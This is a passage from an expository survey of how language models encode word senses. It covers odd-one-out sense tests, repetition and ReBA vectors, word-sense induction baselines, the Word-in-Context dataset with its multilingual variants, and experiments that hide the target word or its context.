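All the example sentences end with "bank", so a decoder-only model has processed the clue by the time it reaches the word. Suppose instead that *x* is "The bank was covered in grass" and *a* is "The bank approved his mortgage". The text up to "bank" is the same, so the two vectors are identical. This makes *d*(*x*,*b*) equal to *d*(*a*,*b*) and *d*(*x*,*c*) equal to *d*(*a*,*c*), so the first condition becomes an equality and the odd sentence can at best tie with *a*. If all four sentences begin with "The bank", every distance is zero and the rule can do no better than chance.

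Exact ties are probably rare in real questions. A more common problem would be earlier words that differ but have nothing to do with the sense, as in "Yesterday the bank" and "In the end the bank". The four vectors then differ, so the rule picks an odd one out based on irrelevant words.

In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this handicap with five-word sentences containing a subject, a verb and an object. They trained classifiers to predict a property of one word, such as whether the subject is a living thing, from the vector of a single word, trying each word in the sentence in turn. Accuracy was high with BERT's vectors whichever word they used, but poor with those of the decoder-only Llama models whenever the vector came from a word before the one whose property was being predicted.

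They also tested Llama models that other researchers had altered so that every token could draw on the whole sentence, and had then given some extra training to adapt to the change. This let tokens use later words but weakened the models' use of earlier ones. Accuracy now fell the farther the vector's position was after the target word. A further round of contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of similar sentences together and pushes others apart, mostly fixed this.

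Two-way attention without the contrastive training lowered the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama on Word-in-Context pairs and raised that of a 7-billion-parameter one. So a decoder-only model may score low because its attention is one-way, but making the attention two-way doesn't reliably raise the score.

The handicap also doesn't affect every task. The unaltered Llama models did about as well as BERT at predicting how concrete people judge a word to be in a given sentence. A word's usual meaning may largely predict those judgments, whereas an odd-one-out question uses the same word four times, so only the context distinguishes the uses.

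### Repeating the sentence and mixing in later words

A simple way around the handicap is to give the model the sentence twice. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting vectors echo embeddings. When the model reaches "bank" in the second copy, it has already processed the whole first copy, so the vector for the second "bank" can include clues that came after the word.

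Springer and colleagues checked that this happens. They had GPT-4 write sets of three sentences with the same first half. One sentence's ending paraphrased the first sentence's ending, and the other's had a different meaning. Without repetition, the vectors for the shared half are necessarily identical across the three sentences. With repetition, they were typically closer when the endings had similar meanings, so they must have contained information about the endings. Repetition also improved scores on standard tests of whole-sentence embeddings.

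Duan and colleagues compared three kinds of vector:

- **Ordinary vectors** come from a single copy of the sentence.
- **Repeated-sentence vectors** come from the target word's last occurrence after repetition, as in echo embeddings.
- **ReBA vectors** (short for Retrieval Backward Attention) combine the target word's vector with those of the tokens after it.

ReBA uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It takes the weight between a later word and the target word and uses it in the opposite direction, so that if "mortgage" drew heavily on an earlier "bank", its vector gets a large share in the new vector for "bank". For a sentence of *n* tokens, repeated once, the new vector of the token at position *i* is

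$$\mathbf{e}_i=\sum_{k=i}^{2n}\alpha_{i,k}\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

where **v**ₖ is the model's vector at position *k* and α is the weight from the attention calculation. The sum starts at the target word in the first copy and runs to the end of the second. Nobody has to train anything, because the model stays as it was and only the way of reading its vectors changes.

On whole-sentence tasks, repetition helped, and ReBA helped GPT-2 much more than LLaMA-2. These are average scores over 31 Chinese datasets, with the last token's vector standing for the sentence:

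| | GPT-2 (Chinese) | LLaMA-2 7B (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.9 | 39.5 |
| Sentence repeated once | 29.1 | 47.3 |
| ReBA, sentence repeated once | 36.3 | 48.0 |

The odd-one-out questions gave a different result. Duan and colleagues tested Chinese versions of LLaMA-2 and Falcon, plus Qwen and BaiChuan, each with about seven billion parameters. Repetition alone lowered accuracy, which surprised them. ReBA raised accuracy well above that of ordinary vectors, and further repetitions did not raise it more. They plot these accuracies instead of listing them, on a scale that runs from 45% to 85% for SLPWC and from 30% to 60% for the converted questions, so the converted set appears to be considerably harder.

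One plausible reason repetition hurts, even though it lets the word's vector include the later clue, is that the final layer of a decoder-only model prepares the prediction of the next token. In a second copy, the model can predict each token by copying what followed the first time. The vector at "bank" may then mostly reflect the next word, which differs between sentences for reasons unrelated to sense. Whole-sentence tests would suffer less, particularly when they average over many tokens. The procedure may also matter, since Springer and colleagues told the model to rewrite or repeat the sentence, while Duan and colleagues describe the input as just the repeated text. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

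### Better sense encoding, or more context?

ReBA uses the same model, so its gain comes from what it adds to the vector, not from the model encoding senses better. There are two accounts of what ReBA adds.

The first is that ReBA adds context words. If *a* continues with "mortgage" and *b* with "loan", the new vector for "bank" contains some of "mortgage" in *a* and some of "loan" in *b*, and those two words already have similar vectors. A sentence that continues with "grass" ends up farther away. Kober and colleagues' method of adding up the neighbours works in the same way, and it doesn't need to represent the two senses of "bank". In both methods, the target word's own contribution can cancel out of a Euclidean distance. With ReBA, this happens when two sentences begin identically and the word gets the same weight in both.

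The second account is more favourable to the model. The vector at "mortgage" depends on the preceding context, including "bank", so it may encode which kind of bank the sentence is about. ReBA would then be collecting sense information from the later tokens, where the model keeps it when the clue comes after the ambiguous word.

Comparing the three kinds of vector doesn't show which of these accounts is right. One useful control would drop the target word's own vector from the sum, and another would replace the target word with a neutral one before running the model. If accuracy stayed the same after the replacement, the rest of the sentence would be enough to explain it. If accuracy fell, that would suggest the model's processing of the ambiguous word contributes to it. Without such controls, ReBA's higher accuracy is good evidence that ordinary vectors were missing useful context, but weak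 evidence about word senses.

### What can give the answer away

Duan and colleagues print an example from SLPWC for the word 中学 (*zhōngxué*), which usually means a secondary school but can also mean traditional Chinese learning as opposed to Western learning. The second sense belongs to the debates of the late Qing dynasty and is best known from a classical-style slogan about making Chinese learning the foundation and Western learning the tool. A sentence with this sense will probably mention reformers or Western learning and use old-fashioned phrasing, while a sentence about secondary schools will mention pupils or teachers. A model could find the odd sentence out from a change of topic or register, even if 中学 were blanked out.

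The converted questions have a similar weakness, partly because the majority sense needs at least three sentences and many senses in Yan and colleagues' data have fewer. About 65.5% of senses have under ten sentences and 18.4% have only one. A sense with one or two sentences can appear only as the odd one out. Most of the senses with a single sentence are obsolete, and that sentence is an example from the dictionary entry. When the random draw picks such a sense, the question contains three modern sentences and an older one, so style alone may be enough to answer it.

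The requirement also makes the three sentences that share a sense more likely to use a well-attested one, which models handle best. Yan and colleagues used part of their data to train ESCHER, a system that reads a sentence together with all the definitions of the target word. It scored 91.7 on each word's most common sense, but only 52.6 on senses with five or fewer training examples. The models behind the odd-one-out scores did not learn from labelled examples as ESCHER did, so the gap may differ in size for them, but pretraining text also contains far more of the common senses.

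Other features of the data make the questions harder for reasons unrelated to telling senses apart. The automatic merging left duplicates in the sense inventory. For 接受 ("to accept"), two of the five entries describe taking over property under a decree, and another, "to receive", falls within a broader entry. Yan and colleagues allowed for this by having annotators tick every entry that applied. But if a conversion treats entries as separate senses, it could produce a question in which the word means the same thing in all four sentences and the "correct" answer is arbitrary.

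The labels are also uncertain. The two annotators of a sentence agreed 68.8% of the time. A reviewer settled the rest, but annotators challenged 22.8% of the reviewers' decisions, and 36% of those challenges succeeded. Differences in style between sources could also cause errors in the distance rule. About half the sentences came from the web and half from edited text, so a question may contain one informal web sentence and three newspaper sentences. The rule could then pick the web sentence because of its style, even if it uses the word in the same sense as two of the others.

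These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured how large each is. The lower scores on the converted set could mean that its sense distinctions are finer, that some of its answers are wrong, or that its sentences vary more in style. A fairer version would merge the duplicate entries and draw all four sentences in each question from one kind of source.

### How much 300 questions can show

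With 300 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{300}}\approx 0.057$$

or nearly six percentage points either way. At 80% accuracy, it is about 4.5 points. A model that scores 53% on SLPWC is therefore hard to tell from one that scores 50%, and small ups and downs between one repetition and two may be noise.

Comparisons between methods can be more precise than this, because every method answers the same questions and only those on which two methods disagree affect the comparison. Suppose two methods disagree on 60 questions, and one is right on 36 of them and the other on 24. That is a lead of four points, but 60 coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. If they disagree on only 20 questions and split them 16 to 4, the lead is again four points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only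 about 1% of the time. A reader can't tell from a chart of accuracies which case applies. ReBA's advantage over ordinary vectors is wide enough, and consistent enough across models, that sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

### Grouping uses with no hint about the number of senses

The odd-one-out format makes the task easier by guaranteeing that there are exactly two senses and that they divide the sentences three to one. This leaves only four possible groupings, compared with 15 if the number and sizes of the groups were unknown. The distance rule depends on this guarantee because it always selects an odd sentence, even if all four share a sense.

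Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, argue that the usual tests of word-sense induction are unrealistic because they consist mostly of frequent words with several senses. A system that processes a whole corpus must also recognise which words have only one sense. They therefore selected nouns, verbs and adjectives at random from SemCor, a hand-labelled English corpus, keeping every word that occurred at least twice. Their development set has 15,308 uses of 1,271 words, and their test set, with different words, has 15,445 uses of 1,287 words. The average word has about two senses.

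They scored the clusters with a measure called F-B³. For each use of a word, precision is the proportion of its cluster that has the same sense. Recall is the proportion of all uses with that sense that are in its cluster. The score combines the averages *P* and *R* as

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a word has eight uses in one sense and two in another, and a system puts all ten in one cluster, precision is 0.8 for the first eight and 0.2 for the other two, which averages 0.68. Recall is 1, so *F* is about 0.81. For a word with only one sense, a single cluster gives an *F* of 1.

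Putting all uses of a word in one cluster was therefore a strong baseline. These are the scores on the development set, out of 100:

| Method | F-B³ |
|---|---|
| All uses of a word in one cluster | 73.6 |
| PolyLM, which learns several sense vectors per word | 73.0 |
| Clusters of BERT-large vectors | 71.1 |
| LSDP, which clusters uses by the substitutes BERT suggests | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o, asked to label each use with a sense | 66.9 |
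| Llama 3.3 70B, asked the same | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked the same | 59.7 |
| Every use in its own cluster | 24.1 |

None of these methods beat the baseline. Adding up to 150 unlabelled sentences per word from Wikibooks before clustering raised the BERT result, but on the test set it reached 74.0, just under the baseline's 74.4. The only system that clearly beat the baseline scored 76.0 with the help of Wiktionary. It used the dictionary's examples to train the embeddings and to force some uses into the same cluster, and it used the dictionary's number of senses as an estimate of how many clusters to form.

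The three prompted language models are from 2024, so their scores don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. Some of their errors also had little to do with meaning. The Llama models lost track of the task after about 300 sentences, and all three models sometimes refused or added explanations that were hard to process automatically.

Whether a system beats the single-cluster baseline also depends on the measure and the part of speech. On normalized mutual information, which measures how informative the clusters are about the senses, PolyLM scored 33.6 and the baseline 28.1. On F-B³, clusters of BERT vectors fine-tuned on Wiktionary scored 67.8 for verbs, which had the most senses, compared with 65.7 for the baseline. The baseline scored higher for nouns and adjectives, which had fewer senses. The vectors contain usable information about sense, but a system that splits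 every word will often split words that have only one meaning, and an odd-one-out test never penalises this.

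## Same meaning or not: the Word-in-Context dataset

An odd-one-out question guarantees that one of its four sentences uses the word differently. Word-in-Context (WiC) gives no such help. Each item has two sentences that share a noun or a verb, and a system has to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados give these examples:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Same meaning? |
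|---|---|---|
| "Air pollution" | "Open a window and let in some air" | Yes |
| "Justify the margins" | "The end justifies the means" | No |
| "... trash on the bed of the river" | "... a glass of water next to my bed ..." | No |

### The dataset WiC replaced

Stanford Contextual Word Similarity, from 2012, was the earlier standard test of meaning in context. It has 2,003 pairs of words, each word in its own passage, and ten online workers rated how similar the words in each pair were. A model's score is the rank correlation between the similarities it computes and the workers' average ratings.

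The workers often disagreed. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of workers, and of 0.52 between one worker and the average of the others. Because word2vec reached 0.65 even though it ignores the passages, they concluded that models had already passed the upper limit set by human agreement.

The 0.52 isn't a true ceiling, though, because it includes each rater's own noise, which a model need not share. If two raters correlate at *r* and their disagreements are independent noise, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is

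$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}=\frac{10\times 0.35}{1+9\times 0.35}\approx 0.84$$

A perfect model's correlation with that average would be the square root of this value, about 0.92, so models could still improve a lot on word2vec.

The more serious problem is that word2vec could score 0.65 without using the passages. The two words differ in 92% of the pairs, so a model can do well just by capturing how similar they usually are. WiC rules this out by always comparing two uses of the same word.

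### Building the pairs

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados started with example sentences that illustrate word senses, taking 23,949 from WordNet, 10,564 from Wiktionary and 636 from VerbNet, a database of English verbs. They paired examples of the same word and labelled each pair "same" or "different" according to whether both examples illustrate the same sense. In the development and test sets, no word has more than three pairs and no sentence appears twice. Half the pairs in each set are "same", so chance accuracy is 50%.

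WordNet's senses are often too fine for this purpose. It lists more than 40 for the verb "run", including "move fast" and "travel rapidly". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore removed every pair whose two senses are directly linked in WordNet, share a parent, or belong to the same one of its 44 broad categories, such as shape, substance or event. This rule would also remove some easy contrasts, such as a writing pen and a pig pen, because WordNet classes both as artifacts. But it made the dataset clearer. On a sample of 100 removed pairs, two people agreed with the official answer only 56% and 58% of the time.

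After some further cleaning by hand, these pairs remained:

| | Pairs | Nouns | Verbs | Different target words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,428 | 49% | 51% | 1,256 |
| Development | 638 | 62% | 38% | 599 |
| Test | 1,400 | 59% | 41% | 1,184 |

Only 36% of the target words in the test set also occur in the training set, and no sentence occurs in both. A system therefore gains little from memorizing facts about particular words.

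### The human score

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados asked four people to label 100 pairs each from the test set, judging whether the two uses of a word would belong to the same dictionary entry. The four weren't lexicographers and had no dictionary, so they didn't know how many senses a word was supposed to have. They scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%, and the average of 80% became the standard human score for WiC.

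The figure is rough because it rests on about 400 answers, which gives a margin of error of four points either way before allowing for differences between people. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados treat it as an upper bound on performance, but they also say that people would have scored much higher if they had seen the sense definitions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of comparisons between models and people, lists it among the unreliable human baselines.

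Two of the annotators had 50 pairs in common and agreed on 80% of them. If each had erred independently on a fifth of the pairs, they would have agreed on only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Fifty pairs is a small sample, but the higher agreement suggests that people tend to disagree with the official labels on the same pairs, and some of those labels may be debatable.

### Four ways to get an answer

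WiC specifies the question but not how to get an answer from a model. The method used affects both the score and what the score means.

The simplest method labels a pair "same" if the cosine similarity of the target word's two vectors is above a threshold. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tried thresholds in steps of 0.02 and kept the one that did best on the development set. Because this method doesn't change the vectors, high accuracy is evidence that uses with the same sense lie closer together than uses with different senses.

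A low score is harder to interpret, because one threshold has to serve every word. Suppose a model produces these invented cosines:

| Target word | Two uses with the same sense | Two uses with different senses |
|---|---|---|
| "bed" | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| "justify" | 0.60 | 0.45 |

For each word, the uses that share a sense are closer together than the uses that don't. In a matching question in the style of Kober and colleagues, with one same-sense option and one different-sense option, choosing the closer option would therefore give the right answer for both words. A single threshold must be above 0.70 to reject the different senses of "bed" and no higher than 0.60 to accept the matching uses of "justify". No threshold does both, and the best one gets three of the four pairs right.

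More generally, suppose that different-sense pairs of a word *w* have a cosine of *b*<sub>w</sub>, and that same-sense pairs are higher by a fixed amount *g*. One threshold works for all words only if

$$\max_w b_w-\min_w b_w < g$$

In the example, *g* is 0.15 but the two baselines differ by 0.25. Real baselines may vary with a word's frequency or with how similar its sentences are in style. A separate threshold for each word isn't practical either, because the test set has only about 1.2 pairs per word.

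Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, avoided the threshold. They grouped about 53,000 uses of nouns from SemCor into clusters by their BERT-large vectors and averaged each cluster into a single "concept" vector. Two uses count as having the same meaning if they have the same nearest concept. On the nouns in WiC's test set, two versions of this method scored 58.8% and 59.7%. A weakness of this rule is that two very similar uses can fall on opposite sides of a boundary between concepts.

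A second method trains a classifier on the two vectors, which can pick out the directions that matter for sense and ignore the rest. The design of the classifier matters a great deal. Suppose it joins the two vectors **x** and **y** end to end and gives them a weighted sum, answering "same" when the result is positive:

$$f(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{y}+c$$

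Let **s** be the vector for one sense of a word and **t** the vector for another. Then, whatever the weights are,

$$f(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{s})+f(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{t})=f(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{t})+f(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{s})$$

Correct answers would make both terms on the left positive and both on the right negative, which is impossible, so such a classifier fails even when the vectors separate the senses perfectly. A classifier with a hidden layer can make the comparison, but it has to learn how from the training pairs.

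A third option is to fine-tune the whole model. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, put both sentences into BERT-large as one input and trained it together with a simple classifier. The model could then use each sentence when representing words in the other, and so make the comparison that a weighted sum can't. A good score shows that the model can learn the task from a few thousand examples, but gives little evidence of how the senses were arranged in its vectors beforehand, since training changes the vectors.

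The last method is to ask the model directly whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. This comes closest to testing whether the model uses what it encodes. It also largely removes the limitation of one-way attention, because both sentences are complete before the model begins its answer. But a wrong reply may mean that the model misinterpreted one of the sentences, failed to compare them, or divided the word's senses differently from the dictionary.

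### The first results

The original results, now mainly of historical interest, cover the first two methods. The trained classifier was a small network with 100 hidden units. These are the accuracies on the test set, in percent:

| | Threshold | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **One vector per use** | | |
| BERT-large | 63.8 | 57.4 |
| BERT-base | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| Context2vec | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| ELMo, first layer | 57.1 | 56.4 |
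| ELMo, three layers combined | 56.3 | 57.2 |
| **One vector per sense** | | |
| DeConf | 62.1 | 52.4 |
| SW2V | 59.1 | 54.1 |
| JBT | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| **Whole sentence** | | |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 61.0 | 54.2 |
| Small recurrent network | – | 53.1 |

Context2vec and ELMo, two contextual models from before BERT, both did worse with a threshold than the plain average of word2vec vectors, which has no separate representation of the target word. With 1,400 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so even BERT-large's lead over that average is only modest evidence that its vectors for the target word helped.

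DeConf, the best of the models with one vector per sense, had an advantage because it builds its vectors from WordNet, which also supplied many of WiC's labels. SW2V similarly relies on BabelNet. JBT, which finds senses by clustering, without a dictionary, scored only 54.5%.

The scoring method made as much difference as the model. For BERT-large, the threshold beat the trained classifier by more than six points, and for DeConf by almost ten. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados suggest that the training set was too small. Joining two BERT-large vectors gives 2,048 numbers, so a first layer with 100 units would have more than 200,000 weights to learn from 5,428 pairs. BERT-large's 57.4% with the classifier therefore doesn't show that its vectors lack information about sense.

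### From SuperGLUE to prompted models

WiC became widely used as one of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding with a public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large and reported a score of 69.5%, about six points above the threshold result. They banned systems from using the labelled example sentences in WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, because a program could look up many of the answers there.

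Later fine-tuned models reached the high 70s on WiC. By October 2022, the best average over all eight SuperGLUE tasks was 91.3, above the human estimate of 89.8. On WiC, the leading models were still slightly below the human figure, but that figure is rough, so the gap is weak evidence that people do better on the task.

Prompted models did far worse at first. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) note in *WiC is Not WSD* that GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored close to chance, though both are much larger than BERT. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled pairs can teach a model how the dataset distinguishes senses, whereas a prompt with a few examples gives it little information about this. The low scores are therefore poor evidence about what GPT-3's vectors contained.

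Zhou and colleagues tested six newer open models. They avoided the original test set because the models might have seen it in training, and made 1,185 new pairs from the example sentences in WordNet 3.1. This helps only in part, since WordNet is also public and a model may have seen the sentences beside their definitions. These are the accuracies when the models answered without first explaining their reasoning:

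| Model | Two sentences only | With a list of candidate senses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 75.1 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 69.9 | 76.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.1 | 64.1 |

All six models score well above chance. They date from late 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The scores also can't be compared directly with the human score of 80%, because the new pairs may include fine distinctions that WiC's pruning would have removed. Asking the models to explain before answering didn't help on these pairs. When the prompt didn't include the candidate senses, it lowered the average from 67.7% to 66.8%.

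On a second set of pairs with coarser senses, Zhou and colleagues found that the models were strongly biased toward answering "different". Half the pairs had the same sense, but the models answered "different" 69% of the time when they were not given a list of senses or asked to explain. They were right on 94.0% of the "different" pairs and only 55.8% of the "same" pairs.

This looks like the threshold problem again, with the language model setting the threshold. A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy this loses. It treats each answer as a noisy measurement compared with a cut-off, and assumes the noise is equally large for both kinds of pair. Under those assumptions, a neutral cut-off with the same measurements would raise accuracy from the language models' average of 74.9% to about 80%. The misplaced cut-off therefore explains some of the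 errors, but probably not most of them.

### Pairs in other languages

Raganato, Pasini and colleagues (2020) extended the dataset to twelve more languages in *XL-WiC*. They used versions of WordNet for nine of them, including Bulgarian, Chinese and Danish, and Wiktionary for German, French and Italian. They paired the example sentences as in the English dataset and pruned the WordNet pairs by the same rule. Wiktionary lacks the links between senses that the rule requires, so the German, French and Italian pairs kept their finest sense distinctions.

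Farsi needed a different procedure because its WordNet gives only one example per sense, so it can't supply two sentences that use a word in the same sense. An annotator sorted the examples into "same" and "different" pairs by hand, and was told to choose distinctions that people would find clear.

To check the data, Raganato and colleagues asked native speakers to label 100 pairs in each of seven languages. The table compares the speakers' accuracy with that of the larger version of XLM-R, a multilingual model related to BERT. The model had trained only on the English pairs.

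| Language | Source of the pairs | Native speakers | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | WordNet, sorted by hand | 97 | 75.3 |
| Danish | WordNet | 87 | 71.1 |
| Chinese | WordNet | 85 | 73.2 |
| Italian | Wiktionary | 78 | 64.9 |
| Korean | WordNet | 76 | 69.6 |
| Japanese | WordNet | 75 | 63.8 |
| German | Wiktionary | 74 | 65.8 |

XLM-R did best on the three languages where people also did best, so some of the variation between languages probably comes from how clear the pairs are. A low score in Japanese therefore doesn't by itself show that the model handles Japanese badly.

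Fine-tuning on the 48,042 German training pairs raised XLM-R's accuracy to 84.0%, ten points above the native speaker's. The speaker had seen only a few labelled examples, while the model could learn how the German Wiktionary divides senses. The model also learned about particular words, since its accuracy was only 72.5%, close to the human score, on target words missing from the training set. By contrast, the French model CamemBERT did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar words.

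Martelli, Kalach and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 2*, created sentence pairs by hand in Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Russian. Their dataset, MCL-WiC, includes pairs whose two sentences are in different languages. In one, the English sentence contains "mouse" and the French sentence contains its translation, but the correct answer is "different" because the two words have different meanings in these sentences. A system can't solve such a pair by spotting shared neighbouring words. Two annotators agreed on about 95% of the English pairs and 90% of the Russian ones.

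Some languages have no large digital dictionary to take examples from, so for *SenWiCh*, Goworek, Karlcut and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences from ordinary text in ten languages: Azerbaijani, Kannada, Korean, Marathi, Polish, Punjabi, Swahili, Telugu, Urdu and Vietnamese. They chose ambiguous words, mostly from dictionaries, and usually sampled between 100 and 1,000 sentences for each. A language model then computed a vector for each use of the word, and a program grouped the vectors and plotted them as points. Native speakers read the sentences that the points represented and assigned them to senses.

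The plot makes rare senses much easier to find. One Kannada word means "opinion" in 96% of its uses and "religion" in the other 4%. An annotator reading at random would need about 25 sentences to find one where it means "religion". Of the sentences the program placed in the "religion" group, 36% used the word in that sense, so the annotator would need to read only about three.

Goworek and colleagues then divided the sentences into training, validation and test sets and paired each one with up to 16 others in the same set. They fine-tuned XLM-R to produce similar vectors for uses of a word in the same sense and dissimilar vectors for uses in different senses. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they processed the two sentences separately and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, using a threshold tuned on the validation set. Average accuracy over the ten languages was 65.9% after training on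 the target language alone, 71.0% after training on English alone and 72.0% after training on both. With English-only training, accuracy ranged from 62.4% in Telugu to 82.2% in Marathi.

The way the sentences were found may have made the test easier. If annotators picked uses from clear groups in the plots, the dataset will contain too many uses that language models already separate. XLM-R, the model under test, was also one of the models used to make the plots for several languages, including Marathi. Goworek and colleagues reduced this risk by favouring widely scattered points and checking every label by hand, but a random sample of sentences would be a fairer test. Some of the scores also depend on very few words. Vietnamese has only 11, and because each sentence can appear in many pairs, one hard word can lower the overall score.

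## Hiding the word or its context to see what a task measures

Because the two sentences of a WiC pair share their target word, a system might do well by comparing the surrounding words and ignoring the target. Liu and colleagues measured how far this happens by hiding parts of the input in eleven datasets. One WiC pair, whose correct answer is "different", looks like this in each condition:

| Condition | First input | Second input |
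|---|---|---|
| Full | "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs." | "The breed of tulip." |
| Context only | "Google represents a new ___ of entrepreneurs." | "The ___ of tulip." |
| Word only | "breed" | "breed" |
| Labels only | nothing | nothing |

BERT was fine-tuned separately for each condition so that it could learn from whatever input remained. When all the input is hidden, the model can learn only how common each answer is.

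People did the same tasks on four of the datasets. For each kind of input, two annotators answered 100 questions each. When the word was missing, the instructions encouraged them to guess it first. For "___ clothes" and "She ___ her blouses", a natural guess is "iron", which means the same in both.

### From scores to bias

Let *F* be the accuracy on full input, *C* on context only, *W* on the word only and *L* on labels only. Liu and colleagues define

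$$\text{context bias}=\frac{C-L}{F-L},\qquad \text{word bias}=\frac{W-L}{F-L}$$

A context bias of 0 means the context alone doesn't help, and a bias of 1 means it works as well as the full input. Subtracting *L* removes the accuracy a system can get without using the input.

Their AM²iCo results show how the measure works. AM²iCo resembles WiC, but each pair has one English sentence and one in another language, here Chinese. These are the accuracies in percent:

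| | Context only | Word only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69 | 68.5 | 87.9 |
| BERT | 66 | 61 | 71 |

With *L* at 50 for both, the context biases are

$$\text{people: }\frac{69-50}{87.9-50}\approx 0.50,\qquad \text{BERT: }\frac{66-50}{71-50}\approx 0.76$$

BERT has the higher bias even though it was slightly less accurate than people when given only the context. Restoring the word raised people's accuracy by 19 points and BERT's by only five. The ratio therefore depends as much on a system's gain from seeing the word as on its accuracy without it, and is best read alongside the accuracies.

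### Three kinds of task

Averaged over three training runs, BERT's biases vary widely across the development sets. The results for the last two tasks come from a version of BERT trained on medical text.

| Dataset | Task | Context bias | Word bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Same meaning or not | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| MCL-WiC, English | Same meaning or not | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| AM²iCo, English and Chinese | Same meaning or not | 0.77 | 0.67 |
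| WSD | Choose among the word's senses | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Sense retrieval | Find the sense in all of WordNet | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| AIDA | Find the Wikipedia page for a name | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Wiki | Find the Wikipedia page for a phrase | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| WikiMed | The same, for medical topics | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| COMETA | Find the medical concept | 0.03 | 1.02 |

On WiC, BERT did at least as well with the target word hidden as with it visible. Its lead over the label baseline was 1.06 times as large with the word hidden, but for a lead of 15 or 20 points, that is a difference of only about one point of accuracy.

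WSD and sense retrieval use the same sentences but give almost opposite results, because the format of a task can change how much a system needs the target word. In WSD, the system receives the definitions of the target word's senses, so its answer is still limited to those senses when the word is masked. In sense retrieval, the system has to search all of WordNet, and without the word it has little to narrow the search.

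The other retrieval tasks are at the opposite extreme from WiC. Many names and technical terms have only one plausible referent, so context adds nothing. It can even cause errors. One WikiMed sentence mentions the orchids Miltonia and Miltoniopsis, and the task is to identify the second. The model retrieved the entry for Miltonia when given the sentence, but the correct entry when given only the name.

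Word bias can also arise in a task that ought to have none. The German part of XL-WiC always compares two uses of the same word, so the word alone shouldn't help predict the answer, but BERT's word bias was 0.90. Liu and colleagues traced this to the training pairs. A typical word has the same answer in 87% of its pairs, so a model can learn that one word usually goes with "same" and another with "different". This probably helps explain why XLM-R, after training on the German pairs, did much worse on words that weren't in the training data.

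### Why people do worse without the word

With the target word hidden, people scored 61% on WiC and BERT scored 65%. Some of the human errors came from plausible guesses at the hidden word rather than from misunderstanding the sentences. In the "breed" example, an annotator guessed "type" and answered "same", which is right for "type", but changed the answer to "different" after seeing "breed". For "Kill the engine" and "He kills the ball", an annotator guessed "hit" and also answered "same".

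Liu and colleagues looked at 20 pairs where BERT gave the official answer with the word hidden but an annotator didn't. In 11 of them, the annotator had thought of another suitable word that changed the correct answer. When the researchers put those words into the sentences and ran BERT again, it kept its original answer in seven of the 11 cases. For example, it still answered "different" when "type" replaced "breed".

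Liu and colleagues tested only 11 cases, which they drew from pairs that BERT had already answered correctly from context alone. Because of that selection, seven in 11 probably overstates how often BERT ignores the word in WiC generally. But the experiment does test whether BERT uses the word, because it changes the word and keeps the context the same.

### What the hidden-word score does to the argument

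When a model that never saw the target words does as well on WiC as one that did, the second model's score is weak evidence that it represents the senses of those words. The usual argument is that a model could hardly answer so many pairs correctly without representing those senses, but the second model could have scored about the same without being able to tell one sense of "breed" from another. The word-overlap baseline and the cancelling static vector raised the same doubt about the 2017 dictionary task.

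A good reply to this is that context determines sense, so any system that separates the two meanings of "bank" has to use the neighbouring words. Liu and colleagues expected WSD and WiC to depend heavily on context by design. A model that succeeds without seeing the word may also be doing more than crude topic matching. BERT is trained largely by filling in blanks, so its vector for the blank in "She ___ her blouses" may well encode something like ironing or washing. Liu and colleagues allow that such models may be better than people at using partial input.

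I think the reply is a good answer to the claim that BERT has no grasp of word senses. The masking results don't establish that claim anyway, because they come from separately trained models, and the one that saw the full sentences may have used the target word even though another model could manage without it. But the reply doesn't make the original inference valid, because if two quite different abilities produce the same score, the score can't show which one a model has.

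To test whether a model uses the target word in a given dataset, researchers can give the model and a group of people the same items with and without that word. If people improve a lot when they see the word and the model doesn't, the model is failing to use information the word provides. If neither improves, the dataset can't be used to tell whether the model can use that information.

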